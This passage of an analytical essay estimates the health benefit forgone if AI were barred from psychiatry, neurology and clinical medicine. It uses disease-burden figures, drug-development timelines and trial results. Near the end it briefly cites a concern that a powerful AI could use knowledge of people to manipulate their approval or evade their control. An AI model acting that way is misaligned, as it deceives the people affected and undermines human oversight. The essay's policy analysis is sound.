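Results from animal research are no more decisive. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions obtain regulatory approval* followed 281 treatments for at least ten years after their first animal experiment. Regulators had approved 5% of them overall, 20% of the 15 cancer treatments and none of the 16 for mental disorders. The last figure is weak evidence that psychiatric treatments do worse than average, because a group of 16 treatments that each had a 5% chance would produce no approvals 44% of the time. The evidence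 is stronger for circulatory diseases, including stroke, where regulators approved only 1% of 166 treatments.

### Why past trends mislead

In GBD's figures, the age-adjusted DALY rate for mental disorders rose by 28.9% between 1990 and 2023, while the rate for the 37 nervous-system conditions fell by 27.0% between 1990 and 2021. These trends don't directly measure progress in each field, so they aren't enough to conclude that neurology responds to research and psychiatry doesn't.

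Most of the conditions neurologists treat contributed little to the fall in nervous-system burden. Vaccines, lower blood pressure and safer deliveries produced much of it by reducing deaths from stroke, tetanus, meningitis and brain damage at birth. None of those conditions is on the middle list of excluded diseases, so the trend is almost no guide to what AI could do about Alzheimer's disease or migraine.

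More than two-thirds of the rise in the DALY rate for mental disorders since 1990 came after 2019, in four years that included a pandemic, so the rise doesn't show whether treatments improved. Without the jump in anxiety and depression in those years, mental disorders would have caused about 144 million DALYs in 2023 instead of 171 million, and the rate would have risen by only about 9% since 1990.

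GBD's estimates would also leave out many improvements. They use a fixed mix of severities, so the recorded burden would hardly change if a new antidepressant turned millions of severe depressions into mild ones. Better stroke care, by contrast, shows up at once as fewer deaths. Even accurate trends wouldn't measure the avertable fraction, which depends on the difference between a future with AI and one without. A good treatment can avert a great deal of illness while the total still rises because more people fall ill.

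Trends are a better guide to the size of the gain in fields where death rates have fallen steadily. The nervous-system decline works out to about 1% a year, and Amodei puts the decline in cancer deaths at about 2%. If AI doubled the pace for twenty years, the burden would end up 18% lower than without AI at the 1% rate and 33% lower at the 2% rate. About 25% is a reasonable middle value for diseases outside psychiatry and neurology. Under Amodei's prediction, the same period would include 50 extra years of a 2% annual decline, which would make the burden 64% lower.

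### Two readings of psychiatry's record

Psychiatry has produced few new kinds of treatment in half a century, and most of its drugs derive from accidental discoveries in the 1950s. Of the two plausible explanations, one implies that AI could avert a large share of psychiatric disease, and the other implies a small share.

One explanation is that psychiatric diseases are unusually hard to understand and treat. Psychiatrists define them by symptoms, so a single diagnosis may cover several illnesses with different causes. Many genes each contribute a little to the risk. Animal studies are limited because a mouse cannot report symptoms such as hearing voices. L.E.K., a consultancy, lists similar obstacles for brain drugs in general: poor laboratory models, the barrier that keeps many molecules in the blood out of the brain, and uncertainty about which targets actually cause disease. If AI does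 no better than people have at overcoming these obstacles, it would avert little psychiatric illness, and little health benefit would be lost by keeping it out of the field.

The other explanation is neglect. *Increasing psychopharmacology clinical trial success rates with digital measures and biomarkers* reports that around 70% of patients with major depression do not recover fully on their first antidepressant, and that about 30% of cases of depression and schizophrenia resist treatment. Yet the US National Institute of Mental Health cut funding for clinical trials in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and depression by 90% between 2016 and 2019. AI could make its easiest gains in a field where so many patients lack an effective treatment and so few people are testing new ones.

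The history of xanomeline supports this view. Researchers saw in the 1990s that it reduced psychotic symptoms, but its effects on the gut made it too unpleasant to take, and its developers gave up. Another company later combined it with trospium, an old drug that blocks xanomeline's effects outside the brain. The FDA approved the combination for schizophrenia in 2024, making it the first drug with a new mechanism for the disease in decades. Both ingredients had been available for many years, so combining them is the sort of connection Amodei expects AI to make quickly.

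Neuroscience may also be becoming less neglected without AI. L.E.K. reports that the number of neuroscience drugs in development has grown by about 6% a year over the past five years, partly because companies are trying mechanisms that already work in other fields, such as immunology. If people are about to find the easy gains themselves, AI will add less.

The two explanations can both be true, and which matters more depends on whether psychiatry mainly lacks ideas or measurements. AI can supply ideas, but it can't make up for missing measurements until someone takes them, and the ulotaront trials suggest that measurement is a serious part of the problem. The sceptics' argument about data therefore applies more strongly to psychiatry than to cancer, where researchers can at least see and sample the tumour.

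Alzheimer's research is in a better position on this point because it has a blood test for a protein called p-tau217, which Topol says can detect a raised risk many years before symptoms. The test lets researchers choose suitable patients and see whether a treatment is having an effect. But if a drug stops the disease at its earliest stage, the disability it prevents might not have appeared for another two decades, so much of the benefit would fall outside a twenty-year estimate.

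Better drugs would reduce disability sooner in psychiatry. An antidepressant works within weeks if it works at all, and depression often begins in youth, so a better drug would start to avert disability in the year it reached patients. How soon any new drug reaches patients also depends on trials. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo disputes Amodei's view that better drugs would greatly shorten those trials.

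### Working values and their effect

The share of health benefit lost depends only on the ratio between the fields' percentages. The table therefore holds other diseases at 25%, which is what doubling the pace of progress would give, and varies the percentages for the remaining fields.

| Group | Avertable fraction over twenty years | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders, substance use and self-harm | 20% | 10% to 50% |
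| Neurological disorders | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| All other diseases, including stroke | 25% | held fixed |

The values for the first two groups are judgements. Psychiatry starts below 25% because its measurements are weak and its most advanced AI-derived drug failed, but only slightly below because much treatable illness remains and treatments act fast. Its upper limit is high in case neglect turns out to be the main explanation. Neurology loses some of its benefit to the long delay in Alzheimer's disease, and its drugs are approved a little less often than average.

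The share of AI's benefit that would be lost depends heavily on these numbers. Suppose that excluded diseases account for 20 of every 100 DALYs, and that the restriction destroys all of AI's benefit there and none elsewhere. If AI would avert 10% of those 20 DALYs and 30% of the other 80, it would avert 2 + 24 = 26 DALYs without the restriction. The restriction would forgo 2 of those 26, or 7.7%. If AI would instead avert 30% of the DALYs from excluded diseases and 10% of the rest, it would avert 6 + 8 = 14, and the restriction would forgo 6 of them, or 43%.

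| Averted in excluded diseases | Averted in other diseases | Forgone share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 25% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 25% | 16.7% |
| 25% | 25% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 25% | 33.3% |
| 30% | 10% | 42.9% |

With the working values, a burden share of 20% becomes a forgone share of 16.7%, a modest correction. Varying only the psychiatry value across its range would move the forgone share from about 9% to 33%, which is more than the uncertainty in GBD's burden figures. The forgone share also exaggerates the difference in health lost between the two extreme cases. It is more than five times as large in the last row as in the first, but only three times as many DALYs are lost, because AI averts less disease in total when it does poorly against the diseases that cause most of the burden.

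## What excluding clinical medicine loses in every other disease

A ban on clinical work reduces AI's benefit in every disease, including those that have little to do with human minds. Suppose the restriction destroys the whole benefit in the excluded diseases and a fraction *r* of it in all other diseases. Let *s* be the excluded diseases' share of the DALYs that unrestricted AI would avert. If AI's whole benefit counts as 1, the excluded diseases supply *s* of it and the others supply 1 − *s*, so:

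forgone share = s + (1 − s)r

With s = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the forgone share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, or 60%. Psychiatry and neurology account for 20 of those 60 percentage points and clinical medicine for the other 40.

Excluding AI from clinical medicine loses more health benefit than the other two exclusions together whenever (1 − s)r is larger than s. This happens once r passes 0.25 if s is 0.2, or about 0.11 if s is 0.1. The forgone share depends much more on r than on s. If r is 0.5, raising s from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the forgone share only from 55% to 65%. If s is 0.2, raising r from 0.25 to 0.75 increases it from 40% to 80%.

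Doctors would still test drugs and treat patients under the restriction, so r is a fraction of the health benefit AI would add, not of the benefit of medicine as a whole. AI could add benefit through new treatments, better use of existing ones, and prevention. The restriction affects these very differently, so each needs its own estimate.

### How long drug development takes

The table gives average stage lengths from two sources. The first column comes from *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, which draws on an analysis by Paul and colleagues. The second comes from *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a handbook from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

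| Stage | Paul and colleagues (years) | RAPS (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery research | 4.5 | not covered |
| Preclinical testing | 1.0 | not covered |
| Phase I | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Phase II | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Phase III | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| **From Phase I to the end of review** | **8.0** | **10.5** |

Studies that follow individual drugs give results near the lower total. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 8.3 years from the first human study to approval for 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. The times ranged from under 5 years to over 20. *Accelerating Drug Development* (Smith, Hart and colleagues) found a median of about 8 years for drugs approved between 2020 and 2024.

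Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written by an IQVIA executive, reports that clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. The gaps between one trial and the next also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). IQVIA runs trials for drug companies and sells services to reduce these delays, but it has less reason to exaggerate the delays than the benefits of its services.

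Excluding the review, the first column shows roughly five years before trials and seven years in them. An AI that halved both periods would save six years. An AI confined to the laboratory would save 2.5 years, so the restriction would lose 3.5 of the six years, or 58%.

If AI shortens the periods before and during clinical trials by the same proportion, the fraction of the time savings lost by keeping it out of trials equals the trials' share of total development time. That share depends on when development is counted as starting. ASPE, the planning office of the US health department, cites averages of 31 months for the non-clinical phase and 95 months for the clinical phase, which would put the loss at 75%. The 31 months probably leave out the early search for a target, where AI might save a lot of time, so 58% is the better starting figure.

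### Better drugs fail less often

AI could save time in drug development and also supply drugs that work more often. The second benefit remains even if humans run every trial.

Without AI, a drug project that starts today reaches patients after 12 years, which leaves 8 years of use within the twenty-year period. With unrestricted AI, it takes 6 years, leaving 14 years of use. Under the restriction, it takes 9.5 years, leaving 10.5. The table combines the two effects by adding the extra years of use for each drug that would have succeeded without AI, then increasing the number of drugs that succeed.

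| Successful drugs compared with no AI | Extra years of use, unrestricted AI | Extra years of use, restricted AI | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 6 | 2.5 | 58% |
| 1.5 times as many | 13 | 7.75 | 40% |
| Twice as many | 20 | 13 | 35% |
| Five times as many | 62 | 44.5 | 28% |

In the second row, for example, unrestricted AI produces 1.5 × 14 = 21 years of use. Patients would have had eight years without AI, so the gain is 13. As the number of successful drugs grows, the loss falls towards 25%, because a drug that nobody would have found without AI still gives patients 10.5 years of use under the restriction, instead of 14.

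A 50% increase in drug approvals is plausible. In Chancellor's figures, 28% of drugs that enter Phase II pass it. Raising that rate to 42% would produce 50% more approvals from the same number of drugs entering trials, provided the success rates at the other stages stayed the same.

The limited evidence comes from small companies, whose AI-enabled programmes had a 75% success rate in Phase I. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that they did about as well in Phase II as similar programmes without AI. If AI had only helped weak drugs get through Phase I, which is easier to pass, more of them should have failed in Phase II. But the sample is small, too few programmes have finished Phase III to judge, and success rates across the industry have not changed.

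In most of these programmes, companies used AI to design a molecule for a target that biologists already knew. In a smaller number, they used it to find the target. The restriction would allow both uses in the diseases that are not excluded. It would probably forbid using AI to choose which patients a drug suits, because that requires patients' records.

Fewer failures would also free up money. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated that developing a drug costs $172.7 million on average, or $515.8 million including the cost of failures. Failures make up about two-thirds of that total. If better candidates halved the cost of failures, the cost per approved drug would drop to about $344 million, and the same budget would pay for 1.5 times as many drugs.

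This assumes that companies run the same number of trials with or without the restriction. If AI could find enough suitable patients to double the number of trials, and each trial were 1.5 times as likely to succeed, there would be three times as many new drugs. Unrestricted AI would then add 34 years of use, compared with 7.75 under the restriction, a loss of 77%. That is an extreme case, since every trial also needs doctors, clinics and willing patients. But human-run trials would become a serious bottleneck if laboratories produced far more good drug candidates than anyone could test.

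### Whether AI could shorten trials

Halving the time spent in trials is a large assumption, and Amodei and Teslo disagree about what would make trials shorter.

Amodei expects AI to produce many more drugs, and better ones. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, quoted by Transformer, he predicts treatments that "work really well out of the blue" and asks regulators not to be excessively sceptical of them. He wants reforms that would speed up approval of the most promising drugs. His argument has some force because a trial needs fewer patients to detect a large effect than a small one.

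Teslo's answer is about endpoints, the outcomes that a trial measures. Finding out whether cancer patients stay in remission for five years takes five years, even if the drug is more likely to work. She agrees that the bureaucracy is too slow, but she wants more early trials, started sooner, whereas Amodei wants early trials to require less.

Both favor better endpoints, such as a blood marker that shows within months whether a drug will extend life. AI might help validate such markers, but Transformer points out that this is circular, because the data would have to come from trials running at today's pace.

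The fastest recent drugs provide some evidence for each side. Sotorasib, a lung cancer drug, went from its first trial to approval in about 2.8 years, according to Smith and colleagues. Its developer, Amgen, chose patients with one particular mutation and ran the first trial straight into the next. The FDA approved the drug because tumours shrank in about 36% of patients, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer, and required further trials afterwards. A strong drug can therefore reach approval very quickly, but this one also needed an endpoint that doctors could measure early.

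Elexacaftor, part of a combination treatment for cystic fibrosis, took 1,043 days without this kind of early approval. Brown and colleagues note that its developer had already brought three other cystic fibrosis drugs to market, each after more than 2,000 days. Experience with the disease and with regulators seems to have shortened the time needed.

Across their whole sample, Brown and colleagues found that accelerated approval, which lets a drug reach the market on an early sign of benefit, was associated with 3.0 years less development time (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5). Priority review, which only speeds up the regulator's review, saved 103 days. This supports Teslo's emphasis on endpoints over paperwork. But the three years may overstate the effect of the endpoint, because the FDA gives accelerated approval to drugs that already look promising for serious diseases.

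Fast cases are also rare. In Smith and colleagues' data, the fastest tenth of cancer drugs finished in less than about 4.9 years, and the fastest tenth of immunology drugs in less than about 6.2. An AI that halved trial times would make an ordinary drug about as fast as the fastest tenth are today.

Heart disease may be harder still. RAPS reports that cardiovascular drugs have the longest Phase III of any field, at 4.2 years, partly because the trials need many patients. Ischaemic heart disease alone causes 193 million DALYs a year, more than the mental disorders cluster, so slow cardiovascular trials have a large effect on r.

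Both Amodei's view and Teslo's reduce the estimated loss from keeping AI out of trials. If Teslo is right that AI can cut only a tenth from the seven years of trials, unrestricted AI saves 3.2 years in total and restricted AI saves 2.5. With 1.5 times as many successful drugs, the loss is about 12%. If Amodei is right that excellent drugs need only short trials, the trials will also be short when humans run them, because laboratory work is what makes the drugs excellent.

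The loss is large only if AI shortens trials by working with patients or their data. It could search records for people who qualify, design a trial that adapts to early results, or validate a new marker. Applied Clinical Trials describes companies already using AI to find and enrol patients, and exploring whether it can shorten the idle time between trials. If such uses cut the seven years by a quarter, the loss would be about 25%. A reasonable working value for new treatments is 30%, with a range of 10% to 60%. This is slightly above 25% because AI might also allow more trials.

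### Diagnosis and care

AI can improve diagnosis and care without new drugs. Hospitals already have antibiotics for sepsis and statins for people at risk of a heart attack, but many patients receive them late or not at all. Any gain from using AI to correct this would come early in the twenty-year period, and a strict ban on AI in clinical work would eliminate all of it.

The largest recent trials are about screening. In the trial described earlier, screening with AI found 30% more breast cancers, which should save lives if the extra cancers were dangerous. But some of those tumours might never have caused harm, and finding a cancer does not always prevent a death.

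Stanford HAI lists two further trials, NOTIFY-1 and NOTIFY-EXTEND, that come closer to a change in treatment. An AI system looked for early signs of heart disease on CT scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. Researchers then tested whether telling doctors about the findings led them to prescribe more cholesterol medication. This is a good example of a gain from existing medicine, because the scan is already done and the drug is cheap.

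A randomised trial with 150 diabetes patients tested a "digital twin", a computer model of each patient that updates with new measurements and helps adjust treatment. Within a year, 71% of participants lowered their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, below 6.5%, the level that usually defines diabetes, while safely taking less medication. Stanford HAI gives no figure for the comparison group, so we can't attribute all of the 71% to AI. The trial was also small, and people who volunteer for a year of close monitoring may be unusually motivated.

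Non-randomised evidence links AI to fewer deaths from sepsis. COMPOSER, a system at UC San Diego Health, monitors more than 150 variables for each patient and warns staff when sepsis looks likely. In a study of 6,217 admissions, deaths from sepsis fell by 17%, or 1.9 percentage points. The hospital estimates that this saves about 50 lives a year.

A second system, developed at Johns Hopkins, now runs in 13 Cleveland Clinic hospitals. Stanford HAI reports an 18.7% relative fall in sepsis deaths and a first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner, but it cites a 2022 paper, so the figures probably predate the 2025 deployment. Care may also have improved for other reasons while hospitals were adopting these systems. Even half of this effect would be large for software that recommends drugs hospitals already stock.

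AI can also give doctors more time. Software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes has spread faster than any other clinical use of AI. In a prospective study of 48 doctors at Stanford, it saved a median of 20 minutes per half-day of clinic. Northwestern Medicine reports that doctors who used such a tool in more than half their appointments saw 11.3 more patients a month. Neither result shows how much patients' health improved.

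Language models look most impressive in tests of diagnosis. One evaluation tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that many newer ones have surpassed, on 76 real emergency department cases. Its diagnosis was exactly right or very close in 67% to 83% of cases, depending on how much information was available at each stage, and it outperformed two experienced doctors at every stage. But nobody treated those patients on the model's advice. Stanford HAI describes a review of more than 500 clinical AI studies, nearly half of which used exam-style questions and only 5% of which used real clinical data.

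Bad advice would offset some of the benefit. On a benchmark called NOHARM, leading language models made between 11.8 and 14.6 severely harmful recommendations per 100 cases. About three-quarters of these were omissions, such as failing to order an essential test. Doctors miss things too, so the AI rate is hard to interpret without a rate for doctors on the same cases.

These results show that AI can already change care in conditions that kill many people, but researchers have measured health outcomes in only a few of those conditions. The results do not give a total in DALYs. The gains could be larger where doctors are scarce, but most of the evidence comes from well-staffed hospitals in rich countries.

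The size of this loss depends on how strictly developers apply the restriction. A system trained only on mammograms learns almost nothing about how people think, so a lenient rule could allow it. Most authorised AI devices are for radiology, so exempting them would preserve much of the benefit. The note-taking software would be among the first tools excluded, because it learns from thousands of hours of patients describing their fears and symptoms to doctors.

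### Prevention

AI could also help people avoid illness. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* attributes 1.27 billion DALYs to three groups of risks. Behavioural risks account for 808 million, metabolic risks such as high blood pressure for 507 million, and environmental and occupational risks for 445 million.

The three figures add up to far more than 1.27 billion because many DALYs have causes in more than one group. For example, smoking and dirty air can both contribute to the same case of lung disease. About 475 million DALYs have only behavioural causes, which is 37% of the attributable burden and 17% of the world's total.

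GBD defines "behavioural" broadly enough to count a baby being born too small as a behavioural risk, so the 37% figure does not mean that 37% of prevention requires an AI system that understands behaviour. The table converts GBD's percentages for some of the largest risks into DALYs. The last column is a judgement about what would reduce each risk. The rows overlap, so their DALYs should not be added together.

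| Risk | GBD group | DALYs in 2023 (millions) | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | Metabolic | 235 | Mostly drugs, also less salt in food |
| Particulate air pollution | Environmental | 230 | Cleaner fuels, vehicles and stoves |
| Smoking | Behavioural | 162 | Taxes, drugs, help with quitting |
| High blood sugar | Metabolic | 162 | Drugs and diet |
| Low birthweight and early birth | Behavioural | 146 | Nutrition and care in pregnancy |
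| High body weight | Metabolic | 137 | Drugs and diet |
| Poor growth in children | Behavioural | 84 | Food, clean water, treatment of infections |
| Lead exposure | Environmental | 73 | Removing lead from pipes and products |
| High alcohol use | Behavioural | 56 | Taxes, treatment, changing habits |

Knowledge of behaviour is more useful for some of these risks than their group suggests, and less useful for others. Body weight is classed as a metabolic risk, but it depends on what people choose to eat. A government can reduce smoking, a behavioural risk, with a tax and doesn't need a detailed theory of why any particular person smokes.

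Trends in exposure give some further evidence. GBD scores exposure on a scale where 100 means everyone faces the highest risk. From 2010 to 2023, the score for smoking fell from 19.2 to 16.2, the score for poor diet hardly moved, from 38.6 to 38.4, and the score for high body weight rose from 17.2 to 20.4. Over the same years, the DALY rate from unsafe sanitation fell by more than half, perhaps because pipes and toilets work without anyone having to change their tastes. A better understanding of people could help most with diet, or weight-loss drugs could largely bypass that problem.

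Of the 808 million behavioural DALYs, about 270 million come from low birthweight, poor growth and iron deficiency, ignoring overlaps, and AI could reduce those without a human model. The other 540 million or so come from smoking, alcohol, drug use, diet, unsafe sex, violence and similar causes. If half of the possible reduction in these requires knowledge of how people behave, a rough estimate of the loss from the restriction is 270 million DALYs, or 21% of the attributable burden. The loss is 11% if a quarter of the reduction requires that knowledge, and 42% if all of it does.

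The one-half figure is a guess. Some of these DALYs come from addiction and self-harm, which are already on the list of excluded diseases, so the figure for other diseases should be a little lower. I think 20% is a fair working value for prevention outside the clinic.

This loss would remain even if the restriction allowed clinical work, because an AI system that learned why people keep smoking would be learning about human minds in any setting.

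### A working value for r

Combining the three estimates requires weighting new treatments, care and prevention by the share of AI's benefit in other diseases that each would bring. No study provides these weights. Giving new treatments half the weight is a moderate choice, because most of those drugs would arrive late in the twenty-year period. Care gets a larger weight than prevention because hospitals can adopt software faster than governments can clean the air. Prevention that doctors prescribe, such as blood pressure tablets, counts only as care, to avoid counting it twice.

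| Source of benefit | Share of AI's benefit in other diseases | Part lost | Contribution to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatments | 50% | 30% | 0.15 |
| Diagnosis and care | 30% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Prevention outside the clinic | 20% | 20% | 0.04 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.49** |

The result, r, is close to 0.5, and more than half of it comes from diagnosis and care. It would fall to 0.35 if care brought 10% of the benefit and new treatments 70%, and rise to 0.63 if care brought 50% and new treatments 30%. With the original weights, r would be 0.34 if enough image-reading software were exempted to save half of the benefit in care.

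Several assumptions could be wrong in the same direction, so 0.25 to 0.7 is a sensible range for r. With s at 0.2, the share of health benefit lost would be between 40% and 76%. Even if r is only 0.25, the ban on clinical work would lose as much health benefit as excluding psychiatry and neurology.

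## What patients in the excluded fields would still gain

The calculation so far has treated all of AI's benefit in the excluded diseases as lost, a loss fraction of 1. The true fraction is probably lower. AI could still study cells, proteins and other diseases, and some of its discoveries would help people with depression or dementia. Human researchers might also get more done than they do now, and some treatments would only be delayed.

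As with *r*, only the benefit that AI adds counts, so progress that psychiatrists and neurologists would make without AI doesn't reduce the loss.

### Discoveries made in other fields

AlphaFold can help psychiatry without a human model, because it predicts the shapes of brain receptors the same way it predicts those of any other protein. In *AlphaFold accelerated discovery of psychotropic agonists targeting the trace amine–associated receptor 1*, Díaz-Holguín, Saarinen and colleagues (2024) used it to find compounds that activate a receptor of interest in psychiatry. Ulotaront, the schizophrenia drug that failed its Phase III trials, acts on the same receptor, so finding a molecule that fits was not the hardest part. As Transformer points out, AI is best at molecular problems, which are the furthest removed from diseases such as Alzheimer's.

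Drug delivery methods developed in other fields can also be used in the excluded ones. Japan approved Izcargo in 2021 for Hunter syndrome, a rare metabolic disease. The drug is an enzyme attached to an antibody, which carries it across the walls of blood vessels into the brain. Roche is testing an Alzheimer's drug that enters the brain by the same route.

Patents give some idea of how often research in one field helps another. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, traced NIH grants to the papers they funded, and then to the company patents that cited those papers. Half of the patents were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant for. If psychiatry and neurology get as many ideas from other fields as they give, about half of their patented ideas come from research in other fields.

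The crossover estimate from Azoulay and colleagues is probably too high for this purpose. They treated each NIH institute as one disease area, so an idea that moved from the mental health institute to the drug abuse institute counted as crossing over, even though the restriction would exclude both fields. Many patents also never lead to a treatment.

The best current example of a treatment from one field helping patients in another is semaglutide. Companies developed it and similar drugs, which imitate the gut hormone GLP-1, for diabetes and obesity, and some patients then reported less desire to drink. NIH's *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026) describes a trial of 108 people with both alcohol use disorder and obesity. All received cognitive behavioural therapy, plus either semaglutide or placebo each week. Over 26 weeks, heavy-drinking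 days fell by 41.1% with semaglutide and by about 27% with placebo. The drug clearly helped, but people given therapy and a placebo improved about two-thirds as much as those given therapy and semaglutide.

Trials of related drugs provide further evidence. In a trial with 100 patients, those taking pemvidutide cut their heavy drinking by 4.2 days a week and those on placebo by 2.75, according to BioSpace's *Altimmune rises as GLP-1/GIP drug curbs heavy drinking in mid-stage study*. These figures come from the drug's developer, which has not yet published the trial in a journal. Eli Lilly has a similar drug in Phase III trials for alcohol use disorder and depression. Results are expected in early 2028, according to BioSpace's *Lilly presents early data supporting GLP-1/GIP candidate's potential in depression* (2026).

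*When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (Singh and Das, 2026) is more cautious. It finds that the drugs reduce heavy drinking more consistently than total drinking. No randomised trial has shown lasting abstinence or a benefit that continues after patients stop taking the drug.

Still, this progress did not require an AI model of craving. Under the restriction, AI could design the next diabetes drug, patients could report an unexpected effect to their doctors, and human researchers could test that effect.

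The same drug failed in Alzheimer's disease. Studies of animals and of people with diabetes or obesity had suggested that GLP-1 drugs might protect against dementia, so semaglutide's maker, Novo Nordisk, paid for two large trials with 3,808 patients in total. *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)* (2026) reports that semaglutide did not slow the disease. After two years, patients in every group had worsened by a little over 2 points on an 18-point scale of dementia symptoms.

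Alzheimer's researchers often try drugs from other fields. According to *Advances in the treatment of Alzheimer’s disease*, a third of the drugs in trials for the disease in 2025, 46 in all, already existed for another use, and many of them treat cancer, high blood pressure or diabetes. But few Alzheimer's drugs of any kind succeed. *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer’s disease* cites a review that counted 98 failures and two successes in Phase II and III, a 2% success rate, compared with an average of 17.8% across medicine. At that rate, the 46 drugs would produce about one new treatment. The review predates lecanemab and donanemab, which slow the disease modestly, so the current rate may be a little higher.

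General biology offers much less when treatment consists of working with people. The usual treatment for a young child with conduct disorder, one of GBD's 12 mental disorders, is to train the parents, and knowledge of protein structure won't improve that training. Even in alcohol use disorder, Singh and Das say that GLP-1 drugs cannot replace psychiatric or social care for people who drink mainly because of severe anxiety, trauma or insecure housing.

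### Human researchers and single-purpose tools

Human researchers would reduce the loss only if they achieved more than they would have in a world without AI. This could happen, for example, if AI made research on cancer and heart disease much cheaper and funders used some of the savings to hire more researchers in psychiatry and neurology. There is little reason to expect funding to shift quickly, though, since NIH money has mostly stayed with the same diseases.

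Small machine-learning tools are a more dependable source of help. Transformer reports that nearly all large-scale biomedical research already uses such simple techniques. A developer might let neurologists use a program that measures brain shrinkage on scans while keeping general-purpose AI out of the field. A rule that took away even these tools would leave researchers with less than they have today. The loss fraction could then rise above 1, because patients would be worse off than if AI had made no further progress.

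Whether the exception defeats the purpose of the restriction depends on what a tool learns and who else can access that knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about a powerful system that uses information about people to win their approval or evade their control. A program that finds multiple sclerosis on a brain scan contains no information about persuasion and cannot carry out a plan.

A program that estimates suicide risk from a patient's messages is a harder case, because it has to learn how despair appears in language. That knowledge is a model of humans, even if the program outputs only a number. The program is much less dangerous than a general-purpose system with the same knowledge, because it can't write back to the patient. But if a hospital published the messages or a detailed account of what the program had learned, a later general-purpose system could learn the same things by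 training on them.

Papers by human psychiatrists create the same problem, so developers would have to filter them out of the training data anyway. The exception adds little to that work as long as hospitals keep the tools and their data separate. The exception would be much harder to defend if hospitals adapted general-purpose language models for their tools, because those models have already learned about people from text.

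A workable rule might allow tools trained from scratch on scans, genes or laboratory measurements, but forbid tools that learn from what patients say or do. This would help neurology much more than psychiatry, which gets most of its useful information from what patients say and do.

### Gains that arrive late

Suppose unrestricted AI would deliver a steady yearly benefit from year T onwards, and the restriction delays the start by D years. By year H, patients would have had H − T years of benefit without the restriction, and they lose D of them. So:

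share lost by year H = D ÷ (H − T)

If T is 5, D is 10 and H is 30, patients lose 10 of 25 years, or 40%. If D is longer than H − T, they lose all of those years.

A ten-year delay is plausible when humans have to carry a treatment over from another field without AI. The FDA approved semaglutide for diabetes in 2017, and nearly nine years later no GLP-1 drug has approval for alcohol use disorder. Unrestricted AI might have found the effect on drinking much sooner by searching medical records, but trials would still have taken time. *Mechanisms to medicines* estimates that an existing drug can reach patients with a different disease in 3 to 12 years, compared with 10 to 17 years for a new drug.

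The share lost also depends on the period chosen and on whether later benefits count for less. The last column of the table applies a discount rate of 3% a year, so a year of health counts about a quarter less if it comes ten years later. With this discount, the formula becomes (1 − 1.03⁻ᴰ) ÷ (1 − 1.03⁻⁽ᴴ⁻ᵀ⁾).

| Period (H) | Share lost, no discounting | Share lost, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
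| 20 years | 67% | 71% |
| 30 years | 40% | 49% |
| 50 years | 22% | 35% |
| 100 years | 11% | 27% |

Discounting raises the share of benefit lost because the lost years come first. A longer period lowers that share, but patients lose the same ten years of benefit in every row. The avertable fractions estimated earlier cover twenty years, so the first row applies to them.

These figures could easily be too low, because benefits usually build up as more treatments appear, so a delay loses a larger share of them. If the yearly benefit grew steadily from zero, by year 30 it would have grown for 15 years under the restriction and 25 years without it. The total benefit under the restriction would then be 15² ÷ 25², or 36%, of the total without it, so the loss would be 64% instead of 40%.

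The model's percentages also hold only if nobody would have found the treatment by year H without AI. If human researchers would have found it in year 25, AI's contribution is the 20 years before that, and losing 10 of them is a loss of 50%. If they would have found it in year 15, patients under the restriction get the treatment no sooner than they would have without AI, and the loss is 100%. Extending the period past the year when humans would have found the treatment doesn't lower the share any further. The 11% in the last row therefore applies only to treatments that people could not find on their own within a century.

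### The argument that delay costs lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people underestimate the harm of waiting for advanced AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

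His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left, but would have about 1,400 if successful AI kept their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Building superintelligence now would then raise the average life expectancy of people alive today unless the chance that it killed everyone were above 97%. That threshold is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If successful AI added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be one third.

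Bostrom's argument is about when to launch superintelligence, so it applies only partly to a rule that slows some fields of medicine. In psychiatry, the harm from delay would be mostly years of illness, because GBD attributes so few deaths to mental disorders. If AI would avert 20% of the burden of the middle list, each year of delay would add about 71 million DALYs, or 195,000 a day.

Discounting usually favours waiting in Bostrom's model, but it makes waiting look worse in the table above. Bostrom weighs a risk of dying soon against centuries of extra life, and discounting reduces the value of those centuries. The table includes no risk from AI, so discounting only gives more weight to the early years that patients lose.

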